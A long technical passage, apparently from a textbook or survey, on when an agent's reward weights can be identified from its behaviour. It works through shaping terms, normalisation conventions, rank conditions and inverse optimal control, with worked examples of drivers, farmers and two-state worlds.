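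Vectors of length one form a sphere, which is closed and bounded and has no such gap. Gao acknowledges that fixing one coefficient is popular for a good reason, since standard statistical theory then applies without spherical geometry. Fixing a coefficient does little harm if we are confident that it is far from zero.

### Which reported quantities depend on the convention

Gao also defends normalisation by proving that a proper one never changes what we can learn from the data about any quantity. If a quantity is the same for every member of a class, we can compute it from whichever member is most convenient, but if it varies within the class, the normalisation determines which value we report.

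In models of a choice between two options, the choice probabilities and the effects on them of a small change in a feature do not depend on the scale or zero point chosen for the reward. Neither do ratios of weights, except those involving the intercept, which absorbs shifts in the zero point. The level of reward does depend on these choices, and percentage changes in it are even less reliable. Gao compares them to percentage changes in temperature. When a day warms from 1°C to 11°C, the temperature rises by 1,000 per cent in Celsius, 53 per cent in Fahrenheit and 3.6 per cent in kelvins.

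A percentage comparison of two rewards depends on where we put the zero point. The driver's total reward is −9 on the main road and −10 on the ring road, which makes the main road 10 per cent better. If we add 11 to the reward for each trip, the totals become 2 and 1, and the main road is 100 per cent better, although her behaviour is the same. We can instead divide the difference of 1 by her weight on time, which makes the main road worth about 3.3 minutes more to her than the ring road. This figure doesn't depend on the zero point, which cancels in the subtraction, or on the scale, which cancels in the division. Gao shows that the same cancellation works for changes in consumer welfare measured in money, at least in the standard model where all consumers share the same weights.

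### Setting one action's payoff to zero

Economists often deal with shaping by convention too. They choose a reference action, such as staying out of a market, and set its payoff to zero in every state. This is harmless in a one-off choice, because only differences between payoffs affect behaviour, so we can subtract the reference action's payoff from every action's payoff.

In a dynamic problem, a soft-optimal policy leaves one number v(s) free in each state, and the reward is λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]. Setting this reward to zero for the reference action gives one equation per state. Exactly one function v satisfies them all, so the convention selects a single reward function. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that data cannot refute the convention without further restrictions, but that the convention may still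 affect predictions about changed conditions.

*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) studies how to infer the discount factor and applies its method to 583,390 satellite pixels of farmland in Story County, Iowa. Each pixel is 30 metres across and was planted with corn or soybeans every year from 2010 to 2023. Soybeans add nitrogen to the soil, which benefits the following crop, so planting them is partly an investment. The state consists of last year's crop and a low, medium or high index of how far prices favour corn.

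Hao and colleagues set the soybean payoff to zero in all six states. Taken literally, this means that soybeans pay the same whatever their price and whatever grew in the field before. They acknowledge that the true payoff probably varies, since the index itself includes the soybean price, and they work out what the convention does to the corn payoff:

recovered corn payoff = true corn payoff − true soybean payoff − γΔ.

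Here Δ is the expected change in next year's soybean payoff from planting soybeans instead of corn this year. The soybean payoff is also subtracted in a one-off choice, but the term γΔ appears only because the farmer looks ahead.

Hao and colleagues need to know only that growing corn after corn pays at least as well when the index is higher. If Δ is the same at every level of the index, it shifts all the recovered payoffs equally and preserves their order. On that assumption, they estimate a discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848 for the third of fields where farmers plant corn after corn about 40 per cent of the time. The range is also sensitive to how the fields are grouped, and two alternative groupings gave ranges of 0 to 0.954 and 0 to 0.771.

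### Predictions that survive

Suppose, with invented numbers and no price changes, that corn pays 4 after corn and 6 after soybeans, while soybeans pay 3 after corn and 1 after soybeans. The discount factor is 0.9 and the temperature is 1. Then Δ is 1 − 3 = −2. Setting the soybean payoff to zero gives recovered corn payoffs of 4 − 3 + 1.8 = 2.8 after corn and 6 − 1 + 1.8 = 6.8 after soybeans. Both sets of payoffs fit the farmer's present behaviour perfectly, but they don't always agree on what happens when conditions change:

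| Chance of planting corn after corn | True payoffs | Soybean payoff set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Present conditions | 47% | 47% |
| Subsidy of 1 for planting corn | 64% | 64% |
| Corn payoff falls by a quarter | 37% | 50% |

When corn becomes less profitable, the true payoffs imply that the farmer will plant less corn after corn, while the normalised payoffs imply that she will plant slightly more. Cutting the normalised payoffs by a quarter lowers them by 0.7 after corn and 1.7 after soybeans, but the true losses are 1 and 1.5.

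The two sets of payoffs predict the same choices under the subsidy because they differ by a shaping term, and adding the same amount to both leaves that difference unchanged. Scaling down only the corn payoff shrinks the corn part of the difference but not the soybean part, so the difference is no longer a shaping term. If both crops' payoffs fell by a quarter, the predictions would agree again, because three quarters of a shaping term is still a shaping term. Changing the transition probabilities, for example with a fertiliser that replaces the nitrogen from soybeans, can also make the predictions differ.

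In Gao's terms, setting the soybean payoff to zero is an acceptable way to label a class of rewards. The zero becomes a substantive assumption about farming once we treat the labelled payoffs as the farmer's actual payoffs and reduce them by a quarter.

Economists call predictions about changed conditions counterfactuals. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), Aguirregabiria and Suzuki showed in 2014 that the convention is harmless for counterfactuals that add a known amount to payoffs, like the subsidy above. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, give a general framework that also covers other changes to payoffs and changes to the available actions. They stress that a counterfactual may be identifiable even when the payoffs are not. They give examples of identifiable and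 non-identifiable counterfactuals for both firms entering and leaving a market and farmers choosing how to use land.

Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues say in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that the data determine a unique answer for only a narrow set of counterfactuals in dynamic models, and they try to find the range of possible answers for the rest. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* reports, citing earlier work by Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, that when several firms respond to one another, even adding a known amount to payoffs may not give a unique prediction.

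Outside data can sometimes replace the convention of setting one action's payoff to zero. The free part of the reward is the value of each state, so an independent measurement of those values would determine it. Hao and colleagues cite two studies by Kalouptsidi, one of bulk shipping from 2014 and another from 2018, that avoided the convention by using external data on entry costs and scrap values to estimate the value function.

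## When features and varied environments determine the weights

Setting one action's payoff to zero picks a reward from the identified set without making the set smaller. We need an assumption about the form of the reward, or behaviour from more than one situation, to shrink the set. We assume for now that the observer sees every state and action and knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the temperature, which we set to 1.

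### One agent and a list of features

If the reward is w·φ(s, a), changing the weights by d changes the reward by d·φ(s, a). Since a soft-optimal agent's policy determines the reward up to a shaping term, two weight vectors that differ by d are indistinguishable exactly when some function v satisfies

d·φ(s, a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

for every state and action. The weights are identifiable if this can happen only when d is zero.

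We can write this as a rank condition. Let Φ be the matrix with one row for each pair of state and action and one column for each of the K features. Let D have the same rows and one column for each state, so that Dv lists the values of v(s) − γE[v(s′)]. The weights are identifiable if and only if

rank [Φ D] = K + |S|,

which means that no column of the combined matrix is a weighted sum of the others. The columns of D are always independent of one another, for the same reason that a reward has only one value function.

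The condition doesn't involve the policy, so we can check a list of features before observing the agent. The matrix has |S||A| rows, so the condition also limits the number of features, K, to at most |S|(|A| − 1), the number of independent equations that a policy provides. If the features can add up to a constant, the rank is at most K + |S| − 1, because a constant is itself a shaping term. When the rank equals this bound, we can recover the reward up to a constant.

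Take the world with two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "move", with a discount factor of 0.9. Here are three possible features next to the general form of a shaping term:

| State and action | Being in B | Moving | Arriving in B | Shaping term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1v(A) |
| A, move | 0 | 1 | 1 | v(A) − 0.9v(B) |
| B, stay | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1v(B) |
| B, move | 1 | 1 | 0 | v(B) − 0.9v(A) |

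Suppose the features are "being in B" and "moving", and we change their weights by d₁ and d₂. The first row requires v(A) to be zero. The other rows then require d₂ = −0.9v(B), d₁ = 0.1v(B) and d₁ + d₂ = v(B). Adding the first two equations gives d₁ + d₂ = −0.8v(B), which equals v(B) only if v(B) is zero. Then d₁ and d₂ are also zero, so we can recover both weights.

A cost of moving makes the agent reluctant to leave either state, while a reward for being in B draws it towards B from both. Suppose the agent moves out of A half the time and stays in B 88 per cent of the time. The log odds of ending the step in B are then 0 from A and 2 from B. Half their difference is the cost of moving, 1, and their average is the discounted advantage of being in B at the next step, γ(V(B) − V(A)), also 1. We can then work back through the value function to get a weight of 0.68 on being in B. If γ were zero,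 we could not recover the weight on being in B, because an agent that ignores the future has no reason to move towards B.

We now replace "moving" with "arriving in B", where an agent that stays in B counts as arriving there again. Setting v(A) = 0 and v(B) = 1 gives the shaping term (0, −0.9, 0.1, 1), which equals "being in B" minus 0.9 times "arriving in B". We can therefore shift the weights along the direction (1, −γ) without changing the policy. This works because an agent that arrives in B now will be in B at the next step, and a reward of 1 at the next step is worth 0.9 now. With weights of either (1, 0) or (0, 0.9), the agent ends its step in B 71 per cent of the time, from either state.

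The same reasoning covers rewards that depend only on the state, which amount to one feature per state. An undetectable change to such a reward must come from a v whose expected next value is the same under every action. Cao and colleagues prove that we can recover a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when only constant functions v have this property. For deterministic transitions, they give a check that needs no algebra, in which two states are linked whenever the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state. The policy determines the reward up to a constant if and only if chains of links connect all the states.

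All of this assumes that the list of features is complete. If there are fewer than |S|(|A| − 1) features, some policies can't be fitted by any weights, and observing one of those policies would show that something is missing. In the two-state world, however, the policy supplies only two numbers, and weights on "being in B" and "moving" can fit any two. Suppose the agent's only reward is a bonus of 1 for choosing to stay in B, which neither feature describes. A weight of 1.06 for being in B and a penalty of 0.5 for moving reproduce its policy exactly, although its true reward has no penalty for moving. The rank condition ensures that at most one set of weights fits, but those weights can be wrong if a feature is missing.

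### Tasks with a known last step

An agent with a deadline changes its policy as the deadline approaches, and this change gives information about its reward weights. At the last step, only the immediate reward matters. One step earlier, the agent also cares about where it will be at the last step. The log odds of ending in B at the last step therefore equal the weight on arriving there, while at the step before they equal that weight plus 0.9 times the weight on being in B. An agent with weights (1, 0) would end in B 71 per cent of the time at the earlier step and 50 per cent at the last, whereas one with weights (0, 0.9) would do so 71 per cent of the time at both. This difference makes it easy to distinguish the two weight vectors, which we could not tell apart before.

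As we saw earlier, a deadline does not help if the reward may change from step to step.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) shows when a deadline is enough to recover an unrestricted reward in a deterministic environment. If there is no discounting and the starting state is fixed, the probability of each trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The observer therefore learns all the totals up to a common constant. Recovering the individual rewards from these totals is like working out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that show only the items bought and the total. It requires enough trajectories that combine states and actions in different proportions.

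To determine when such trajectories exist, Kim and colleagues draw a graph with a node for each state-action pair. If the agent can get from any node to any other, a long enough horizon determines the reward up to a constant exactly when the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the lengths of all its cycles. A single action that keeps the agent in the same state is enough to make the graph aperiodic, since it creates a cycle of length one. They therefore advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values in a maze to let the mouse stay still.

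A chessboard shows why periodicity is a problem. If every move takes the agent to a neighbouring square, it alternates between black and white. All trajectories of a given length from a given starting square then visit white squares at the same times, so adding any amount to the reward for white squares changes all their totals equally.

Random transitions can also make rewards hard to identify. Kim and colleagues consider an environment in which the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does. Giving one state an extra reward of 10 would not change the agent's policy, because the agent can't make that state more likely.

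Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to random transitions and to tasks with any known final reward. For each possible sequence of actions, they calculate a vector of the expected discounted time the agent spends in each state. If the agent could be in any state just before the end, the policy determines the reward up to a constant if and only if |S| of these vectors are linearly independent.

In their example, A leads to B or C, C leads to B, and B leads back to A. Without discounting, an agent that starts in A and passes through seven states, counting the first, can have visit counts for (A, B, C) of (3, 2, 2), (3, 3, 1) or (4, 3, 0). These three vectors are linearly independent, so trajectories of this length are enough.

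Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, avoid listing action sequences, whose number grows exponentially with the horizon. They treat the reward and the value function at every step as unknowns. Each step t, reachable state and action then gives one linear equation:

log π_t(a | s) = r(s, a) + γE[V_{t+1}(s′)] − V_t(s).

The reward is identifiable up to a constant if every change in the unknowns that keeps all the equations true changes the reward only by a constant. A computer can check this in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

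With features, an undetectable change in the weights must produce a reward change that lies in both the set of undetectable reward changes and the set of rewards that the features can express. The same condition applies to an agent with no deadline, but an agent with a deadline has a separate value function for each step, and its changing policy provides many more equations.

Shehab and colleagues tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid, where an agent took 15 steps and could move in four directions. Each action succeeded with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent moved to a random neighbouring cell or stayed put. The agent's behaviour determined the reward up to a constant, but no longer did so when they removed the possibility of staying put, as the chessboard argument predicts. In another version, a wall forced the agent to travel up the left-hand column before going anywhere else, and its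 behaviour did not determine the rewards along that column.

They then assumed that only the distances to two landmarks, a burger joint and a charging station, mattered to the agent. In the grid with the wall, the reward could be recovered exactly for three of the four landmark placements they show. In the fourth, a combination of the two distances was constant across the grid, so the reward could be recovered only up to an added constant. This happens, for example, when the landmarks are in opposite corners, because the two distances then add up to 8 in every cell, and raising both weights by the same amount shifts the reward equally everywhere.

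To use any of these results, the observer must know when the agent's task ends and what reward, if any, comes at the end. The last frame of a recording is usually not the end of the task.

### The same reward in two environments

Without a deadline, we can get the extra equations by observing choices made with the same preferences under different conditions. The driver who took the main road on 73 per cent of mornings gave us only one equation, 10w_T − 4w_J = 1. When roadworks make the two roads equally slow, her log odds of taking the main road become −4w_J. If she then takes it on 12 per cent of mornings, w_J must be 0.5, and the first equation gives w_T = 0.3.

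Two agents with different discount factors can provide the same kind of evidence. In the two-state world, the log odds of ending in B are the weight on arriving in B plus the discount factor γ times the weight on being there. Suppose the log odds are 0.9 for an agent with γ = 0.9 and 0.5 for an agent with γ = 0.5. If both agents have the same weights, the weight on being in B must be 1 and the weight on arriving there must be 0.

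For an unrestricted reward, each agent's policy determines the reward once we know that agent's value function. Writing D₁ and D₂ for the shaping matrices of the two environments, we get

r = log π₁ + D₁v₁ = log π₂ + D₂v₂.

This gives |S||A| equations for the 2|S| unknown values in v₁ and v₂. Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if D₁v₁ = D₂v₂ only when v₁ or v₂ is constant. They prove that at most one reward then fits both policies, up to an added constant.

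Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this definition into a test that we can run on a computer. They proved that two agents' policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

rank [D₁ D₂] = 2|S| − 1.

Each environment leaves an |S|-dimensional set of reward changes that do not affect the policy. With two environments, only changes in both sets remain undetectable, and the rank equals 2|S| − 1 when constant changes are the only ones in both.

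The test is simpler if the environments differ only in their discount factors. In the equation D₁v₁ = D₂v₂, subtracting the row for one action from the row for another in the same state cancels v₁(s) and v₂(s), so γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂ must have the same expected next value under both actions. If only constant functions have this property for all states and actions, γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂ is constant. The original equation then makes v₁ − v₂ constant too, and since the discount factors differ, v₁ and v₂ must both be constant. Rolland and colleagues point out that recovering a state-only reward from one agent requires the same condition.

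The two-state world meets this requirement. The flat reward and the toll reward both made an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 choose each action half the time. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would still move out of A half the time under the flat reward, but only 2 per cent of the time under the toll reward. The toll reduces the immediate reward by 9, and a less patient agent gives less weight to the later benefit of moving.

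In numerical experiments, Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random cases with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was always 35, the required 2 × 18 − 1. A modest difference between environments can be enough. On a grid of 100 squares, the test also succeeded when a random step replaced the chosen one 40 per cent of the time in one environment and 20 per cent in the other. It succeeded again when they kept the randomness fixed and changed the discount factor.

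With features, an undetectable change in the weights must produce a reward change that is a shaping term in both environments. Rolland and colleagues express this as the rank of a larger matrix,

rank [D₁ D₂ 0; D₁ 0 Φ] = 2|S| + K,

where the semicolon separates the upper and lower blocks. If the features can produce a constant, a rank one lower is enough to determine the reward up to that constant. A second environment is not always necessary, since one agent was enough to separate "being in B" from "moving". It is useful when some combination of the features is a shaping term in the first environment but not in the second.

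The argument depends on the two agents having the same reward. If no common reward fits both policies, this assumption is false, but a good fit does not prove that it is true. Suppose that neither agent puts any weight on being in B, but the agent with the discount factor of 0.9 puts a weight of 0.9 on arriving there and the other agent puts a weight of 0.5 on it. Their log odds are 0.9 and 0.5, the same as before. If we assume a shared reward, we will again infer that both agents care only about being in B, which is wrong for both. We would make the same mistake if both agents had a weight of 0.9 on arriving in B but the other agent had a temperature of 1.8.

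Observing one agent before and after a change in its environment may be safer, as Rolland and colleagues suggest. For this to work, the agent's preferences must stay the same and its behaviour must have adapted to the change. A driver who hasn't yet heard about the roadworks will take the main road as often as before, and we would wrongly conclude that she doesn't mind the ten-minute delay.

We also need to know the transition probabilities that the agent expects. We may be able to estimate the true probabilities from a long recording, but the agent may expect different ones. Suppose the agent in the two-state world wrongly expects half of its attempts to move to fail. Its policy is then the same as that of an agent with correct beliefs and a discount factor of 0.82. In the earlier example, the correct weight on being in B would then be 0.79, not the 0.68 we inferred. Even when the agent's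 beliefs are accurate, small errors in our estimates can change the rank of the matrix, so we should not rely on the rank alone.

### Variables the agent cannot influence

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of agents is enough to recover an unrestricted reward whenever the state includes an exogenous variable, meaning one whose next value depends only on its present value. Weather and stock prices are common examples.

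Suppose we lower a driver's reward by 5 whenever it rains, whatever she does. She can't change the weather, so every policy loses the same expected total and her choices stay the same. This is true however often it rains and however patient the driver is, so comparing more drivers does not help identify the penalty. Formally, any function h of the weather is a shaping term in every environment, and its potential is the expected discounted sum of h from now on.

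Her behaviour can still reveal effects of the weather that depend on what she does. If she dislikes driving fast in the rain more than driving fast in the dry, she will slow down when it rains. But we can't tell how much she dislikes the rain itself.

Rolland and colleagues illustrate the limit with a grid in which the wind pushes the agent one step at a time. Comparing up to four experts who faced different wind distributions reduced the ambiguity, but adding more experts did not remove what remained. They conjecture that the number four may be related to how many values the wind direction can take.

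The paper's second example is a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies for outside reasons. The model has 400 states, from 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity, and the two environments compared differ in how volatile productivity is. Recovering the reward up to a constant would require a rank of 799, but the rank was only 552. There are therefore 248 independent ways to change the reward without affecting either policy, including adding a constant. Functions of productivity account for only 20 of these, so the exogenous variable is not the only source of ambiguity.

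Rolland and colleagues removed all of the ambiguity by assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of three features: the firm's output, its capital after depreciation and its investment. The rank of the larger matrix was then 803, which equals 2 × 400 + 3, and they could recover the true weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly. This works because productivity enters the reward only through output, which also depends on investment.

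If the manager also disliked low productivity for its own sake, adding a feature for this would make the weights unidentifiable again. But leaving it out would not distort the other three weights, because a feature that the manager can't influence doesn't affect what she does. Omitting a feature therefore distorts the other weights only if that feature affects the agent's choices.

### Environments chosen by the observer

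An experimenter who can design the environments can make them differ in useful ways. Amin and Singh study the case where the experimenter can choose any transition probabilities and observes an exactly optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state. The experimenter can use each environment to test many states at once.

The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose which member of each pair to stay in. The experimenter then pairs the chosen states again, repeating this until only the best remains, and finds the worst state in a similar way. For every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The experimenter adjusts α after each choice to find the value at which the agent is indifferent. This gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 for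 the worst state to 1 for the best.

Each answer halves the remaining range, and the experimenter can adjust all the gambles in parallel, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough. The agent's choices across these environments reveal the relative sizes of the differences between states, while a single policy would only constrain these sizes with inequalities.

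Few experimenters have this much control, so Amin and Singh also consider one who must choose from a limited set of environments, such as mazes on a 10-by-10 grid. Their method repeatedly picks the maze guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of possible rewards. They prove that it needs more mazes than the best possible strategy by only a logarithmic factor. For comparison, they applied a standard method to single mazes, trying 100 mazes and many settings. Even with the best combination of maze and settings, the largest error in any square's reward averaged more than 5, when the highest reward was 10.

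Changing the task can help identify the reward just as changing the environment can. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) assumes that a person has a fixed private reward, to which each task adds a known reward. For example, a good driver is considerate to pedestrians whether the task is to park or to get to work. If the experimenter can choose the tasks, one environment is enough. In each state of this environment, the person can either stay or go to a reference state whose reward is zero. The experimenter raises or lowers the known reward for each state until the person is indifferent between staying and leaving. The number of tasks needed depends on the desired precision but not on the number of states.

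This fails if the fixed environment gives the person too little control. If some combination of features has the same expected total under every policy, no choice of task rewards can reveal the person's weight on it. Such a combination is a shaping term in every state the person can reach, so these are the same combinations that cannot be detected from a single soft-optimal agent's policy.

Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that the experimenter does not choose. A learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one if the proposal is worse than hers by more than ε. With d features, their algorithm makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes for any sequence of tasks. The learner can stop making mistakes and still have the wrong weights. If every task is the same, for example, one demonstration may prevent all further mistakes, but the learner has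 then seen only one policy.

### When the discount factor is unknown

We have assumed so far that we know the agent's discount factor, which sets how much it cares about the future. Behaviour in a single environment does not determine it without further restrictions. In the two-state example, the agent moved out of A half the time and stayed in B 88 per cent of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, we inferred a penalty of 1 for moving and a weight of 0.68 on being in B. With a discount factor of 0.5, the penalty is still 1, but the weight rises to 1.57, because a less patient agent must like B more to make the same effort to get there.

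Hao and colleagues note that a known policy leaves |S| values free and that an unknown discount factor adds one more. We therefore need at least |S| + 1 further restrictions, but setting one action's payoff to zero in every state provides only |S|.

Economists often look for the missing restriction in a variable that affects the agent's future but not its present payoff. Past conditions in a neighbourhood, for instance, may help a family predict how the neighbourhood will change without affecting how pleasant it is to live there now. If families face the same current conditions but different prospects, differences in their choices should reflect how much they care about the future.

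Abbring and Daljord show that, if we exclude values close to one, such a restriction narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, but not always to a single value. Suppose two situations differ only in that, in one of them, an option brings an extra reward of 1 at the next step and an extra loss of 1 at the step after. The difference is worth γ − γ² to the agent now. If its choices imply a value of 0.16, its discount factor γ could be 0.2 or 0.8. A very impatient agent hardly cares about either event, while for a very patient one the two nearly cancel out, so both respond weakly.

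Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that a different kind of restriction gives a unique discount factor. It applies to the combined value of the present payoff and part of the future, and Abbring and Daljord argue that it is hard to justify in practice. Applied studies often cite this theorem for the simpler restriction on the present payoff alone, which it does not cover. Abbring and Daljord find that the simpler restriction does give a unique discount factor for some common problems, such as deciding when to stop an activity for good or when to replace a machine.

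Economic theory can supply other restrictions, such as that a payoff rises with a price or that doubling all the inputs doubles a cost. Hao and colleagues show that restrictions written as equations can narrow the discount factor to the roots of a polynomial, which may again leave several candidates, while inequalities give only a range. Equations can sometimes determine the discount factor even when the payoffs remain undetermined.

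Most applied studies avoid the problem by assuming a discount factor between 0.9 and 0.99. According to Hao and colleagues, studies that estimate the discount factor often find lower values. If the assumed factor is too high, the inferred weights can be wrong even when the features are complete and the rank condition holds.

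## Recovering weights from one segment of an optimal trajectory

The rank conditions above start from a policy, and estimating a policy requires watching the agent face the same choices many times. A recording of a moving car or a robot arm often contains only one trajectory or part of one. That can still be enough to recover the weights if the agent is exactly optimal and can vary its actions continuously. When an optimal driver picks one of two roads, we learn only that her road costs no more than the other, which gives an inequality in the weights. But when she steers, she can turn the wheel slightly more or slightly less, and since neither change affects the cost to first order at her best choice, we get an equation.

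*Inverse Optimal Control from Incomplete Trajectory Observations* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2018) collects these equations into a matrix and uses its rank to tell whether a segment is long enough. In the paper's setting, the agent minimises a cost (a reward with its sign reversed) that is a weighted sum of features. The dynamics are deterministic and known to the observer. The observer sees a run of states and inputs (actions), but need not know when the trajectory began or will end.

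### A driver returning to her lane

Suppose a driver is x_k metres from the centre of her lane after step k, and u_k is the distance she moves sideways during that step. Then

x_k = x_{k−1} + u_k.

The penalty for step k is q·x_k² + r·u_k², without discounting. The weight q measures how much she dislikes being off-centre, and r measures how much she dislikes moving sideways (r is a number here, not the reward function). She starts one metre to the right of the centre. In step t she moves 0.618 metres to the left, which leaves her 0.382 metres from the centre. In step t + 1 she moves another 0.236 metres to the left, and then the recording stops.

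We can find r/q by considering a small detour. She could have moved ε metres less in the first step and ε metres more in the second. This changes her position after the first step, but everything after the second step stays the same, so we don't need to know what happened later. Because her actual path was optimal, the detour must leave the cost unchanged to first order:

2q·x_t·ε + 2r·u_t·ε − 2r·u_{t+1}·ε = 0.

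Rearranging gives

r/q = x_t/(u_{t+1} − u_t) = 0.382/(−0.236 + 0.618) = 1.

One step would not have been enough. Any change to a single move would also change where she is when the recording stops, and the effect of that on her later costs depends on a future we haven't seen. The costate λ measures this effect. It is the marginal effect of the state on all later cost, and after one step it satisfies

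2q·x_t + 2r·u_t + λ_{t+1} = 0.

With q set to 1, this equation holds for r = 1 with a costate of 0.472, and also for r = 2 with a costate of 1.708. In the second case she dislikes moving sideways twice as much, but she has more to gain later from being close to the centre. The next move gives 2r·u_{t+1} + λ_{t+1} = 0, which requires a costate of 0.472 if r is 1 and 0.944 if r is 2. Only r = 1 satisfies both equations with the same costate.

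### The recovery matrix

In general, the state x_k consists of n numbers and the input u_k of m numbers. The dynamics are x_k = f(x_{k−1}, u_k), and the cost of each step is w·φ(x_k, u_k), with K candidate features. (Jin and colleagues number each input by the state in which the agent applies it, and we number it by the state it produces. The argument is the same.) At an optimum, two equations hold at every step:

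λ_k = X_k·w + A_k·λ_{k+1},

0 = U_k·w + B_k·λ_k.

X_k and U_k contain the derivatives of the features with respect to the state and the input. A_k contains the derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one, and B_k contains the derivatives of the state with respect to the input that produced it. Both A_k and B_k are transposed so that the matrix products are defined. The first equation describes how a small change in the state affects the cost, both immediately and through the next state. The second equation means that no small change in the input can reduce the total cost.

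We know all the slopes, because we know the features and the dynamics and can evaluate them at the recorded points. The weights and the costates are unknown. If a segment covers steps t to t + l − 1, we can use the first equation to replace each costate inside it with an expression in the next one, until only the costate just after the segment remains. Substituting these expressions into the input equations gives

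H(t, l)·(w, λ_{t+l}) = 0.

H(t, l) is the recovery matrix. It has ml rows, one for each component of each input, and K + n columns, one for each weight and each component of the last costate. For the driver's two steps, with the unknowns in the order q, r, λ, it is

| q | r | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.056 | −1.236 | 1 |
| 0.292 | −0.472 | 1 |

The only solutions are multiples of (1, 1, 0.18).

Jin and colleagues prove that if the candidate features include all the relevant ones and

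rank H(t, l) = K + n − 1,

then every nonzero solution gives the true weights multiplied by some nonzero number. The proof is short. The true weights and the true costate always satisfy the equations, and with this rank all solutions lie on one line, so they are all multiples of the true one. Candidate features that play no part in the agent's cost get a weight of zero. As with other methods based on first-order conditions, we need a further fact to fix the sign.

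The same equations hold whether the agent has a fixed number of steps and may end anywhere, must end at a given goal, or never stops. These cases differ only in the costate at the end of the trajectory, and the recovery matrix treats the last costate as unknown anyway.

The rank condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the state includes the wind, which the driver cannot influence. The wind's costate does not enter her input equations, so one column of H contains only zeros and the rank cannot reach K + n − 1. The segment may still determine her weights, since only the wind's costate, which we don't need, is left undetermined. We can avoid the problem by leaving the wind out of the state and treating it as a known change in the dynamics from step to step. More generally, these equations determine the weights up to scale exactly when the rank of H exceeds the rank of its costate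 columns by K − 1.

### How long the segment must be

When a new step arrives, we don't have to rebuild the matrix. Jin and colleagues give the update

H(t, l + 1) = [H(t, l); U B]·[I 0; X A],

where the semicolon separates upper and lower blocks, I is the identity matrix, and the slopes are those of the new step. The first factor adds the new input's equations, written in terms of the old last costate. Multiplying by the second factor replaces that costate with the next one.

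Neither adding rows to a matrix nor multiplying it by an invertible matrix can lower its rank. The second factor is invertible whenever A is, so in that case lengthening the segment never lowers the rank. If A is not invertible, part of the state is lost from one step to the next and the rank may fall. Even then, the longer segment gives at least as much information about the weights, because any weights that satisfy its equations also satisfy those for the shorter one.

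Since a matrix with ml rows has a rank of at most ml, the segment must contain at least

(K + n − 1)/m steps, rounded up.

We can also get this number by counting detours. A segment of l steps lets us vary ml input components. A detour must return all n state components to the original trajectory, which leaves ml − n independent detours. Each gives one equation for the weights, and we need K − 1 equations to find K weights up to scale.

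The driver has two weights, one state component and one input, so the minimum is two steps. A two-joint robot arm has four state components (two angles and two speeds) and two inputs, so with three features the minimum is three steps. Each additional candidate feature raises the required rank by one, even if its true weight is zero.

For an optimal trajectory with complete features, the rank stays at K + n − 1 once it reaches that value, because the true solution keeps the columns linearly dependent. Further steps are then useful only for averaging out errors or checking the model.

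### Segments without information

If the driver is already in the centre of her lane and stays there, x and u are zero at every step. Each row of the recovery matrix is then (0, 0, 1), so the costate must be zero but q and r are unconstrained. Staying in the centre is optimal for every positive pair of weights, so observing it for an hour would give us no more information than observing a single step.

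In practice, the estimate becomes unreliable before the driver reaches the centre. She covers the same fraction of the remaining distance at each step, so with perfect measurements every later pair of steps also gives a ratio of exactly 1. Suppose we misread the difference between two successive moves by one centimetre. In the first two steps the difference is 0.382 metres, so the estimated ratio is wrong by less than 3 per cent. Three steps later she is 2.1 centimetres from the centre, and the same error gives a ratio of 0.68 or 1.88.

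When we start recording can matter more than how long we record. Jin and colleagues found the beginning and end of a robot arm's swing more informative than the smoother middle, where they needed longer segments to recover the weights.

A trajectory can also keep moving without adding information. Jin and colleagues simulated a system with two state components and one input, and gave their method four candidate features. From some starting points, the rank stopped rising for several steps because the new rows were linear combinations of the old ones. When they started at step 28, for example, the rank stayed the same for segment lengths five to eight before reaching its maximum.

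### Features that no segment can separate

Some sets of features make it impossible to recover the weights, no matter how informative the trajectory is. Jin and colleagues give the example of a candidate set containing both u² and 2u². We can shift weight from one to the other without changing the cost, so the rank never reaches the required value.

Other cases are harder to spot. Suppose we suspect that the driver also cares about the product x_k·u_k, which is positive when she is moving away from the centre. This looks like a genuinely different feature, and it is not a multiple of x² or u². But because x_{k−1} = x_k − u_k,

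x_k·u_k = ½u_k² + ½(x_k² − x_{k−1}²).

The product therefore amounts to half the cost of moving sideways plus an undiscounted potential-shaping term. Over a segment, this term sums to an amount that depends only on the driver's start and end points, and the unknown costate absorbs any effect of the end point.

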